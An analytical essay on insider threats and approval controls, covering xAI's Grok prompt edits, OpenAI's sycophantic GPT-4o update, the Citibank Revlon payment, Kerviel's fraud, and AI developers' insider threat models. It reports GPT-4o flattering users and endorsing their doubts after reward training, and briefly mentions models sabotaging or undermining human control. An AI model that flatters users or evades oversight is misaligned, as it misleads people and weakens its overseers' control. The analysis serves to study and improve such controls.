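At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* described how Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's existing review of prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification in February. Grok also questioned how many people died in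 the Holocaust around the time of the May edit, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether that edit was responsible.

In July Grok posted antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler. This time xAI blamed a faulty update to the software that prepares the model's input. It said outdated code had made Grok likely to echo extremist posts by users.

| 2025 | Cause that xAI gave | Actor it implies | Remedy that xAI announced | What outsiders could check |
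|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee edited the prompt without approval | A well-meaning employee committing a violation | Reversed the edit | Grok's behaviour, but not who made the edit or why |
| May | An "unauthorized modification" circumvented review | An employee committing a violation, or a malicious insider | Public prompts, stricter enforcement of review, round-the-clock monitoring | The published prompts, but not the review or the monitoring |
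| July | A faulty update upstream of the model | Someone who made an error | Removed the outdated code and restructured the system | Grok's behaviour, but not the code |

xAI supplied every entry in the second column, but it discussed motive only for February. The May edit is the hardest to classify. The employee may have thought, as in February, that it was an improvement, or may have wanted to embarrass the company or spread a political message. A thief using an employee's account would have left much the same trace. Whoever made the edit may have chosen the hour to avoid colleagues, but could equally have been working late. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, but according to Engadget it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, so outsiders couldn't infer how seriously the company took the breach.

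### Whether xAI's remedies fit its explanations

xAI corrected the prompt by reversing the February edit, but that did not prevent another employee from making a change they thought would help. By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and someone bypassed it. Either the process already existed in February and an employee skipped it then too, or xAI introduced it later in a form that an employee could skip.

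The May remedies fit the stated cause better. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's promise of checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt" without review. If the system blocks unreviewed edits, as Google's does for unreviewed code, the employee's motive no longer matters for most purposes. But an administrator who can switch off the review could still bypass it.

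Cheddar reported that xAI was also setting up a monitoring team to respond to incidents at any hour. Such a team would help under any of the three explanations, because its members can notice that Grok's replies have become strange without knowing why. They could then limit the damage, though they would not prevent it.

Publishing the prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, is a weaker safeguard against a rogue employee than it looks, because the employee could change the copy on xAI's servers without changing the published one. Users could ask Grok to recite its instructions, but a chatbot can invent them. To close this gap, xAI's servers would have to issue a signed hash of the live prompt at every change, and an outside auditor would need enough access to confirm that the hash came from the prompt in use.

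Publishing the prompt is more useful against people who have the authority to change it. An expert quoted by Cheddar worried about how easily those in charge of such systems can "manipulate the version of truth" the systems give. If a senior manager wanted Grok to favour a political view, the edit could easily pass review because the reviewer works for the manager. But it would then appear on GitHub, where a journalist could read it.

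The July failure showed that a review gate on prompt edits doesn't necessarily cover the code that assembles the prompt, and that people reading the published prompt can't see that code at work. Removing the outdated code fixed one fault, but to catch the next one, xAI would need to test the whole system on realistic posts, including hateful ones, before each update, and release the update to a few users first. It would also help to know whether anyone reviewed the July update. If so, the reviewers missed the problem and xAI needs better tests. If not, somebody bypassed review again within two months of xAI's promise to prevent it.

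### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI chose to release

In April 2025 OpenAI released a harmful update to ChatGPT even though no one had skipped a review step. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After initial training, the company has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

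The update then went through the usual reviews and did well on automated tests of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, where a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

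Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

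The A/B test added less evidence than OpenAI seems to have assumed. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, and the test then measured whether users liked the result. A model that pleased users too much would score well in both. The testers' evidence was vague, but it was more independent because they were judging whether the model behaved as it should.

The warning was vague, though it looks clearer in hindsight. Some testers worried more about changes in tone and style, and nobody in that round of testing explicitly reported sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the testers' unease and the missing tests as signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That criticism is fair, but the decision wasn't a bypass, because the people who launched the update had the authority to launch it and the testers had no veto.

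### Why a locked gate doesn't restrain leaders

The same harmful update could reach users in two ways. At one company, the release tool requires a sign-off from the testers, and a release operator bypasses it because a customer is waiting. That company can fix the tool so that no release goes out without the sign-off. At another company, the operator waits, the testers report that something feels wrong, and the head of the product reads their report and orders the launch. The tool there already works, and its log would be a complete and accurate record of an authorised release.

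A threat model that lists only bypasses will leave out the product head. Signed provenance wouldn't help, because the company did mean to release the AI model. A second approver might not help either, if that person reports to the product head. The analyst also has to ask who can order a release after a warning and what happens when they do.

Overruling a warning isn't misconduct in itself. A company that dropped every update somebody felt uneasy about would release very little, and making such decisions is part of a leader's job. Controls should therefore allow overrides but make them harder to do badly.

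The most direct control is an independent authority who can refuse a launch and cannot be dismissed or outvoted by the person who wants it. The Deployment Safety Board lacked this independence because the companies that wanted to release the models also ran the board. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise OpenAI's full board, and the committee had a similar weakness because Altman was a member. That September, OpenAI announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a director and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

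A business partner can sometimes fill this role. In August 2025, after testers reported "ugly" safety findings, Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 only to selected customers, in a private preview on its Azure cloud service (Çıtak, 2025, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, citing The Verge). xAI's managers couldn't overrule that decision the way they might have overruled their own staff. But Microsoft controlled only its own service, so xAI could still offer Grok elsewhere.

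Recorded reasons work more slowly. Before the launch, the person who overrules a warning writes down what the testers said, why it wasn't enough and what would change the decision, and signs it. A record written afterwards is much less useful, since by then everybody knows how things turned out. Over time the records also show how good the warnings are, so leaders don't have to treat each one as an isolated hunch. If they overrule the testers 20 times in two years and have to withdraw five of those updates, they can weigh a one-in-four chance of a withdrawal against a week's delay.

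Public notice lets people outside the company examine its decision. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. If OpenAI had published the testers' doubts with the update, users and researchers would have known what to look for from the first day.

Staff can also report skipped reviews, if they can afford the financial risk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company and was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. (OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares and would drop the clause.) Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who advised the whistleblowers, noted that legal protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. Skipping a voluntary safety board's review may well be legal, so an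 employee who reports it could have no protection.

### When a leader claims that a review isn't needed

Leaders can also get past a review by telling staff that it doesn't apply. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described such a case in a deposition played in court in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman once incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Murati testified that she did not believe he had been telling the truth.

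Musk's lawyer made what appears to be the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, claiming that Altman released it without a safety review. An expert witness paid by Musk's side said that a board of directors couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming the allegation was true. Murati's evidence carries more weight because she testified under oath about her own conversation with Altman, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that in 2023 she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity, so the dismissal doesn't settle what Altman told her.

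An operator who releases a model because her chief executive wrongly says that the lawyers have excused it from review makes an honest mistake. She is like an employee tricked by an outsider, and the defences should likewise address the person directing the action. A simple rule would help a lot. A waiver should count only if the person entitled to grant it sends it in writing to the body whose review it replaces. Under that rule, OpenAI's lawyers would have had to write to the safety board themselves, and a false report of their advice would not have waived the review.

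### Shortened reviews and the rules on waivers

Other disputes at OpenAI concern reviews that the company shortened or didn't publish. Sources cited by Fortune (2024) said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its original launch in 2024. An OpenAI representative quoted by Sun Journal said that company leaders had agreed in April of that year on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming. This was sensible because it settled the response before anyone had a result to argue about, and it allowed OpenAI to keep its launch date without ignoring a warning, though it could only help if nine days was long enough to find the problem.

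According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that had accompanied earlier models of its kind. SplxAI, a security firm, tested the model and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to get past safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI may have run its own safety tests, but without a published report, outsiders had to run theirs to learn anything about the model's safety.

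The companies' published rules are clearer about when a review takes place than about who may waive one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, new in 2024, received a scorecard of risks and advised the company's leaders, who kept the decision. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In its account, OpenAI doesn't specify who could lift such a block or whether they would have to give reasons. xAI's promise that employees can't change Grok's prompt without review doesn't make clear whether the rule applies to the executives who employ the reviewers.

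Microsoft's rules on reporting risky projects go somewhat further. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission says that a team working on a "sensitive use", such as one affecting people's physical safety or human rights, must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and complete additional governance steps. A rule like this would make it harder for a product team to claim that nobody had told it to consult the office. The office would also need the power to refuse a project to stop an executive determined to go ahead.

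## Approvals at two banks: Citibank's mistaken payment and Société Générale's hidden trades

Banks have long had rules to stop one person from moving money alone. Usually, a maker enters a transaction and a checker approves it before it takes effect, though large payments may need several checkers. This is a form of multi-party approval, like code review at a software company. It failed in different ways at two banks. At Citibank in 2020, three people approved a huge mistaken payment because they all misunderstood the same software. At Société Générale, a trader spent two and a half years deceiving checkers who mostly did what their procedures required.

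### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. As part of a restructuring, it had to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Instead it sent them nearly $894 million, almost all of it Citibank's own money. This paid off the loan three years early.

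Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in New York, explained the error in his opinion of February 2021. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to make this interest payment alone. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to a "wash account" that kept the money inside the bank.

Citibank required three people to approve the payment. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India, and the final approver was a senior manager at Citibank. To hold back the principal, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but he filled in only the first. The other two saw nothing wrong because they also believed that the first field was enough, although Citibank's manual gave the correct instruction.

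In Reason's terms this was a mistake rather than a slip, since the maker did what he meant to do. A colleague could have caught a mistyped account number by comparing it with the right one. But the colleagues who checked his entry shared his misunderstanding, so it looked correct to them. The manager even read in the request for final approval that the principal was going to the wash account, which was the point he most needed to check.

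Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but the warning didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment. When the error was discovered the next day, the manager at first reported that the software was broken.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, partly because he thought they could reasonably assume that a bank like Citibank had not sent so much by accident. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with the 10 remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

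### What a second and third checker add

If one checker misses 10 per cent of errors, and a second is equally careful and fails independently of the first, together they miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. A third such checker would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. On these assumptions, a company could make almost any error rare by adding checkers.

But suppose that for 5 per cent of errors, all the checkers share one misunderstanding, as they did at Citibank. Out of 1,000 errors, a single checker still misses 100, of which 50 are due to the misunderstanding and 50, out of the remaining 950, to ordinary inattention. A second checker misses the same 50 misunderstood errors. The second checker also misses 50 in 950 of the ordinary errors, so about 2.6 of the 50 that the first checker missed through inattention get past both. Together they miss 52.6 errors. A third checker reduces this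 to about 50.1.

| Checkers | Share missed if failures are unrelated | Share missed if 5 per cent of errors involve a shared misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The third checker catches only two or three more errors per thousand. If the company instead kept two checkers and redesigned the screen to prevent half of the misunderstandings, the checkers would catch almost 25 more. The 5 per cent is invented, and a company would struggle to measure its own figure, because a misunderstanding that everyone shares is hard to notice until it causes a loss. Still, people who had the same training and use the same screen probably share many beliefs about what it does.

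### Rubber-stamping

More checkers can make approval worse, because each may rely on the others. Suppose a checker who works alone misses 10 per cent of errors, but each of three checkers assumes the other two are reading carefully and so misses half. Even if their failures are unrelated, the three together miss 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, which is more than the one checker misses alone.

Batching has a similar effect. In some systems the checker approves a group of transactions at once, so a bad entry can go unnoticed in a reasonable-looking total. Fatigue is also a factor. Managers in government and industry have suggested that people who monitor colleagues or read logs should spend only about a third of their time doing so, because false alarms wear them down.

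Citibank's manager considered the right question, where the principal would go, but answered it wrongly, so he doesn't seem to have been rubber-stamping in the ordinary sense. Telling him to be more careful would have done little good. A company can test whether its problem is inattentive approvers or a confusing screen by occasionally submitting harmless requests with deliberate errors. Approvers who pass a request for ten times the usual amount probably aren't reading. If they catch that but pass a request with one missing setting, they probably need a better screen.

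### How Kerviel hid his positions

Jérôme Kerviel was a trader at Société Générale in Paris. His main job was to quote prices for turbo warrants, a kind of option the bank sold to clients, and to hedge them by taking opposite positions so that the bank lost little whichever way prices moved. His desk had a market-risk limit of €125 million. By the end of June 2007, he had secretly bet €28 billion on a fall in share indexes, according to *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report.

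His hidden bets made a profit of about €1.5 billion in 2007. In the first 18 days of January 2008, he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank discovered these positions on 20 January and sold them over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

To hide the risk, Kerviel entered invented trades that appeared to offset his real ones. The inspectors found 947 of these. To hide profits, which would have revealed how much he was betting, he entered pairs of invented trades at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. This created a false loss of €22.7 million and left him holding no shares. The inspectors counted 115 of these transactions. They also found nine false provisions, which are accounting adjustments that trading assistants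 normally made to correct valuations, but the software didn't stop traders from entering them too.

All these entries had to disappear before somebody checked them, and Kerviel knew when that would be.

| False entry | When staff would normally check it | How Kerviel avoided the check |
|---|---|---|
| A trade with a start date far in the future | A few days before that date | Cancelled it and entered another |
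| A trade with one of the bank's own subsidiaries | When accountants compared the two sets of books each month | Cancelled it before or during the comparison |
| A trade whose other party he listed as "pending" | When staff asked about a mismatch between systems | Cancelled it by the time they asked |
| A provision | At the end of the month | Removed it first |

These monthly checks were reasonable protection against error. If a trader enters a wrong provision on the 5th and forgets about it, it will still be there for the check on the 31st. But the check won't detect a false provision that the trader removes on the 30th. Checking twice a month would halve the time an honest error could go unnoticed, but Kerviel would only have needed to remove his entries twice as often.

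### Alerts closed on his explanations

Kerviel's timing wasn't perfect, and the inspectors later identified 74 alerts about his trades, mostly from 2007, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. In May 2007 staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June accountants found discrepancies of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and a subsidiary's. They accepted the explanation that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty (the other party to the trade) and didn't tell their managers.

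Société Générale found only three cases in which staff failed to follow procedure when making their checks. In most of the other cases, staff asked about a discrepancy, Kerviel gave an explanation and cancelled or changed the trade, and the discrepancy disappeared. Their procedures didn't require them to verify his explanation. This fits a system designed for honest error, where correcting the entry solves the problem. The bank had no control that covered cancelled or modified trades, although a trader repeatedly cancelling trades worth billions of euros warrants attention.

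Kerviel supported his explanations with forged emails on seven occasions. The Paris appeal court's judgment (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2012) lists them, including messages supposedly from Deutsche Bank, JP Morgan and the broker Baader. The inspectors exposed the forgeries by searching the bank's email archive and finding no matching messages from the supposed senders. A checker with access to the archive could have done the same in 2007.

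Kerviel also varied his methods, so that different staff dealt with different anomalies. An accountant might query a strange trade with a subsidiary while a risk analyst queried a breach of a limit, and neither knew about the other's query. Eurex, a derivatives exchange, wrote to the bank in November 2007 and asked, among other things, about a purchase of 6,000 futures contracts within two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance department passed Kerviel's answers to his manager for verification, but the manager didn't react.

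Supervision was sometimes missing altogether. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't replace him until April. In March, Kerviel himself signed off the earnings of his main group of trading accounts, so he was both maker and checker. While the manager's post was vacant, Kerviel's hidden position grew to about €5.5 billion.

The control departments also had too few resources. A separate review by PricewaterhouseCoopers found a "mismatch" between those resources and the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. Busy staff are more likely to accept an answer that closes the query. But more staff following the same procedures might only have asked Kerviel for explanations sooner.

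### The copy he couldn't change

Kerviel's concealment failed because of eight invented trades. He had first named a subsidiary as the counterparty, but in early January 2008 he changed it to an outside broker. The broker had no agreement with the bank to put up collateral against losses, so the bank's systems now calculated a very large risk if the broker failed to pay.

Staff raised an alert on 7 January. One employee asked Kerviel about it and later admitted to the inspectors that she hadn't understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on the evening of 9 January, the alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

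But on 8 January another department had received a copy of the trading data to calculate how much capital regulators would require the bank to hold. Kerviel's cancellation didn't alter that copy. When the department ran the calculation a week later, the eight trades produced an enormous capital requirement, and staff there wanted to know why.

For three days Kerviel kept inventing explanations. According to Société Générale, he falsely claimed that another accounting team had approved his treatment of the trades. One member of that team emailed colleagues asking them to investigate because the amounts were so large, and later described the email as an excess of zeal. When Kerviel learned that the problem was the broker's missing collateral agreement, he said that the trades were really with a different bank, and on 18 January he produced forged emails to support this claim. That evening a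 manager suggested calling the other bank. The call, planned for the Saturday, revealed that the trades didn't exist.

A record that the trader couldn't edit and a question to somebody other than him exposed a fraud that had survived dozens of alerts. The bank hadn't designed either one to catch fraud. Luck also played a part, because the record probably wouldn't have included the trades if he had cancelled them two days earlier.

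### A malicious insider or a rule-breaker seeking profit?

Kerviel doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. The inspectors found no sign that he had taken any of the bank's money. He apparently wanted higher official earnings to get a larger bonus. His bonus for 2006 was €60,000, and he asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of that, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*. He presumably did not want the bank to lose €4.9 billion, so if malice requires a wish to cause harm, he was an ambitious employee who committed a very large violation rather than a malicious insider.

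Part of Kerviel's conduct fits that description well. From 2004 he regularly made unauthorised bets that he closed the same day. He discussed them openly with his manager, who tolerated them. In July 2005 the manager found that he had kept a position of about €10 million overnight and reprimanded him informally. Kerviel's first invented trades date from around the same time. It isn't clear whether they came before or after the reprimand, but he may have learned from it to hide such positions rather than stop taking them.

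Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing, though they denied it. Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* describes a report that found their ignorance "barely plausible", given the number of alerts in 2007. The bank's inspectors concluded that his superiors didn't know about the hidden positions, but the inspectors were investigating their own employer. Even if Kerviel is right, he still forged emails to mislead the staff who checked his trades.

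The French courts treated Kerviel's guilt and the bank's failings as separate matters. In 2010 a Paris court convicted him of breach of trust, forgery, using forgeries and fraudulently entering data. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank's entire loss. In 2014 France's highest court upheld the conviction but cancelled the damages, because the lower court had set them without considering the bank's own faults, as Le Club des juristes (2016) explains. A court in Versailles then cut the damages to €1 million, finding Kerviel only "partially responsible", Euronews (2016) reported. The court blamed the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks for much of the loss, according to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016).

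The same distinction arose when he challenged his dismissal. An employment tribunal ruled in his favour in 2016, but an appeal court found that he had committed gross misconduct. In a passage quoted by the Cour de cassation (2021), the appeal court held that the bank's serious control failings had made the fraud possible but did not make his faults less serious.

For designing controls, Kerviel belongs with malicious insiders. He used legitimate access for a purpose the bank had forbidden, studied the checks, falsified records to get past them and lied when questioned, much as a saboteur would have. A hurried engineer who skips a review may welcome an easier way to comply, but no legitimate process would have let Kerviel bet €49 billion.

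### Finding an accomplice

A maker may also get past a checker by recruiting the checker. The inspectors suspected that Kerviel had recruited his trading assistant, who entered 115 invented trades and seven provisions of more than €50 million each. On 31 December 2007 the assistant sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a sum close to Kerviel's hidden profit. The assistant could have made the entries innocently, by typing in what Kerviel told him, but the email is harder to explain. The inspectors couldn't question him during the criminal investigation and left the courts to decide. By the time of the 2012 appeal, Kerviel was the only defendant. The inspectors' caution was appropriate, because an employer can mistake innocent staff for thieves, as the Post Office did in a case discussed later.

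Whatever he knew, the assistant was poorly placed to act as a check on Kerviel. He belonged to the operations division, which was independent of the trading floor, but his job was to support Kerviel every day. When staff elsewhere asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged, so it looked to them like a second opinion.

Approval rules rely on approvers being independent, so that corrupting three of them takes three times as much effort as corrupting one. Letting people choose their own approvers can undermine this. Suppose an engineer wants to release a planted flaw, and each of her 20 colleagues has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help. Her chance of getting approval is 1 per cent if the release system assigns one colleague at random, but about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰) if she can ask all of them.

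Requiring two approvers helps less than it may seem if she can still choose them. The chance that at least two of the 20 would agree is about 1.7 per cent, which is higher than the 1 per cent chance that a single approver chosen at random would agree. Two approvers chosen at random would both agree about once in 10,000 attempts.

This model leaves out the risk that somebody reports her. Suppose she asks her colleagues one at a time, and each colleague who refuses has a 20 per cent chance of reporting her. Her chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports her falls from 18 to about 5 per cent, and the chance that she is reported first is about 94 per cent. A company is therefore considerably better protected if staff feel able to report such approaches, even if people choose their own approvers.

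The model also assumes that all colleagues are equally corruptible and that she asks them without knowing who is likely to agree. In practice she might know who is in debt or owes her a favour, and she might have authority over some of them. She may not need an accomplice if, like Kerviel, she can deceive an honest approver, in which case random assignment offers less protection.

### Rules for choosing approvers

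To catch errors, an approver needs different information from what the maker had and a plain statement of what the action will do. At Citibank, a screen could have read "This will send $894 million to the lenders. Revlon's interest payment is $7.8 million." Even a checker who knew nothing about the three fields would have seen that one figure was about 115 times the other. Better still, the checker could work out the expected amount from the client's instructions before seeing the maker's entry. Flexcube could also have blocked any payment much larger than the amount the client had supplied.

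The same rule works for the chat filter. An engineer who asks a colleague to approve a change to line 212 is asking that colleague to share her understanding of the code. If the release system first runs the new version on yesterday's traffic, it can show that the old filter blocked 900 requests and the new one would block 40. The approver then has evidence that doesn't depend on what either of them believes about line 212.

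For approval to resist misuse, the approver needs to be independent of the requester, with a different manager and no stake in the requester's results, as well as a different job title. The system should assign the approver at random after the request is final. If the requester withdraws and resubmits a request, it should go back to the same approver. Otherwise, the requester could keep resubmitting until the system assigned a friend.

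She must also be unable to alter the records the approver relies on. Test results should come directly from the system that ran the tests, and a query about an outside party should go to that party. Cancelled requests should stay visible, along with the reasons for cancelling them.

Kerviel's case shows a drawback of random assignment. He benefited from dealing with many different people because none of them saw the whole pattern. A company that rotates its approvers therefore needs to keep each requester's alerts, overrides and cancellations together and have someone independent read them. An approver may reasonably accept an explanation for one odd request, but not if the file shows 38 others.

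Small teams will find these rules harder to follow. If only two engineers understand the filter, they will always approve each other's work, even with random assignment. A clear statement of effects can help here too, because somebody from another team may not be able to judge the code but can still ask why a change described as a spelling correction would let through 860 more requests a day.

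## Which insiders AI developers plan for

Société Générale's controls could correct a trader's mistakes but could not stop a trader who lied. AI developers also have to decide which insiders their defences should stop, and some now put this in writing. Two cases show what insiders at these companies can access.

### An alleged saboteur and a convicted thief

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging the training of an AI model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes the allegation, which Reuters had relayed from a Chinese news source. The intern allegedly manipulated code and made unauthorised modifications. ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern but that reports had exaggerated the damage. The IARPA report doesn't explain how the company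 noticed the changes or ruled out a careless edit, so the case remains an allegation. Still, it suggests that even a very junior employee may be able to disrupt a training run.

The case against Linwei Ding is much better documented because it went to trial. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the chips and software in its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

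A start-up in China also offered Ding a post as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company. Prosecutors said an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office while he was promoting the company in China (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). According to the 2024 indictment, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, then searched his network records and found the uploads.

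A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, less one day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

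At sentencing, the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". His August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The descriptions could both be fair if Ding was persistent but not very skilful, which would mean that a thief without much skill was able to keep uploading confidential files for almost a year.

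Reese and colleagues' other examples also involve alleged theft, including accusations that former Tesla engineers took self-driving code to a Chinese company. Theft may be more common than sabotage, or just easier to discover. A thief has to use the stolen material, perhaps in front of investors, while a sabotaged training run can look like one that went badly by accident.

### Where insiders enter RAND's security levels

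*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, offers a widely used scale for judging a developer's defences. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The scale has five levels, and each names the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
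|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber organisations |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A company at level 2 therefore does not claim to stop its own employees. Level 3 includes them, but their capabilities vary widely. A resentful engineer acting alone may belong at level 3. If a foreign intelligence service recruits her, she can draw on its experts and money, and stopping her is closer to a level 4 or 5 problem.

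The scale is about stealing weights, so it fits neither case well. Ding took designs for data centres, and the ByteDance intern allegedly damaged a model without stealing it. The levels also describe attackers, so they don't obviously cover an engineer who copies the weights to an unprotected server by mistake.

### What the developers say they can stop

Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that "sophisticated insiders" are out of scope for ASL-3, one of the company's graded safety standards, because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, quotes the passage. The exclusion implies that Anthropic aims to stop less sophisticated insiders.

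OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the same guide quotes, says that safeguards need to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". This sounds broader than Anthropic's statement, but it is a goal and doesn't specify how capable an insider OpenAI can currently stop. Anthropic's narrower statement is more useful to a regulator, who can ask what the company does about the people the statement leaves out.

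For Google DeepMind, Delaney and colleagues cite a passage about models that undermine human control, which doesn't mention employees. In a safety case published in 2025, however, DeepMind asserts that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind therefore seems to share Anthropic's assumption that the most skilled insiders are the main worry. Ding's theft doesn't refute DeepMind's claim, because it was neither sabotage nor a takeover, but it shows that oversight at Google could miss an employee's misconduct for a long time.

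AI models may also change which insiders count as sophisticated. Delaney and colleagues point out that an internal model can greatly increase the damage a malicious employee can do. An engineer who knows little about hacking may become a much more capable attacker with a model that is good at it. A developer that excludes sophisticated insiders from its threat model should therefore reconsider who counts as sophisticated whenever it gives staff a stronger model.

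Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate executives from engineers, which none of these statements does. They list insiders as one of four types of actor who might tamper with an AI system, along with states, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They think executives deserve particular scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. Junior researchers are also a risk, because they work directly on training and attract less attention.

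Published documents are also vague about who sets the rules that security controls enforce. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a typical frontier developer using public material. They found fairly detailed descriptions of access controls, monitoring and code review, but often no named owner for the policies behind them. In the same material, they could identify someone with the power to expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody with the power to cut it back.

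Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such owners without naming them. The gap still matters for assessing insider risk, because a list of people with access is as open to tampering as a release policy. Well-meaning staff can also weaken the list by adding reasonable exceptions one at a time, since a reviewer who approves each addition may never look at the whole list.

### What the EU, California and New York require

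The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit about insiders. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including theft and sabotage by the models themselves, and describe their security measures to the European AI Office. The Code binds only its signatories, but other developers must still show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

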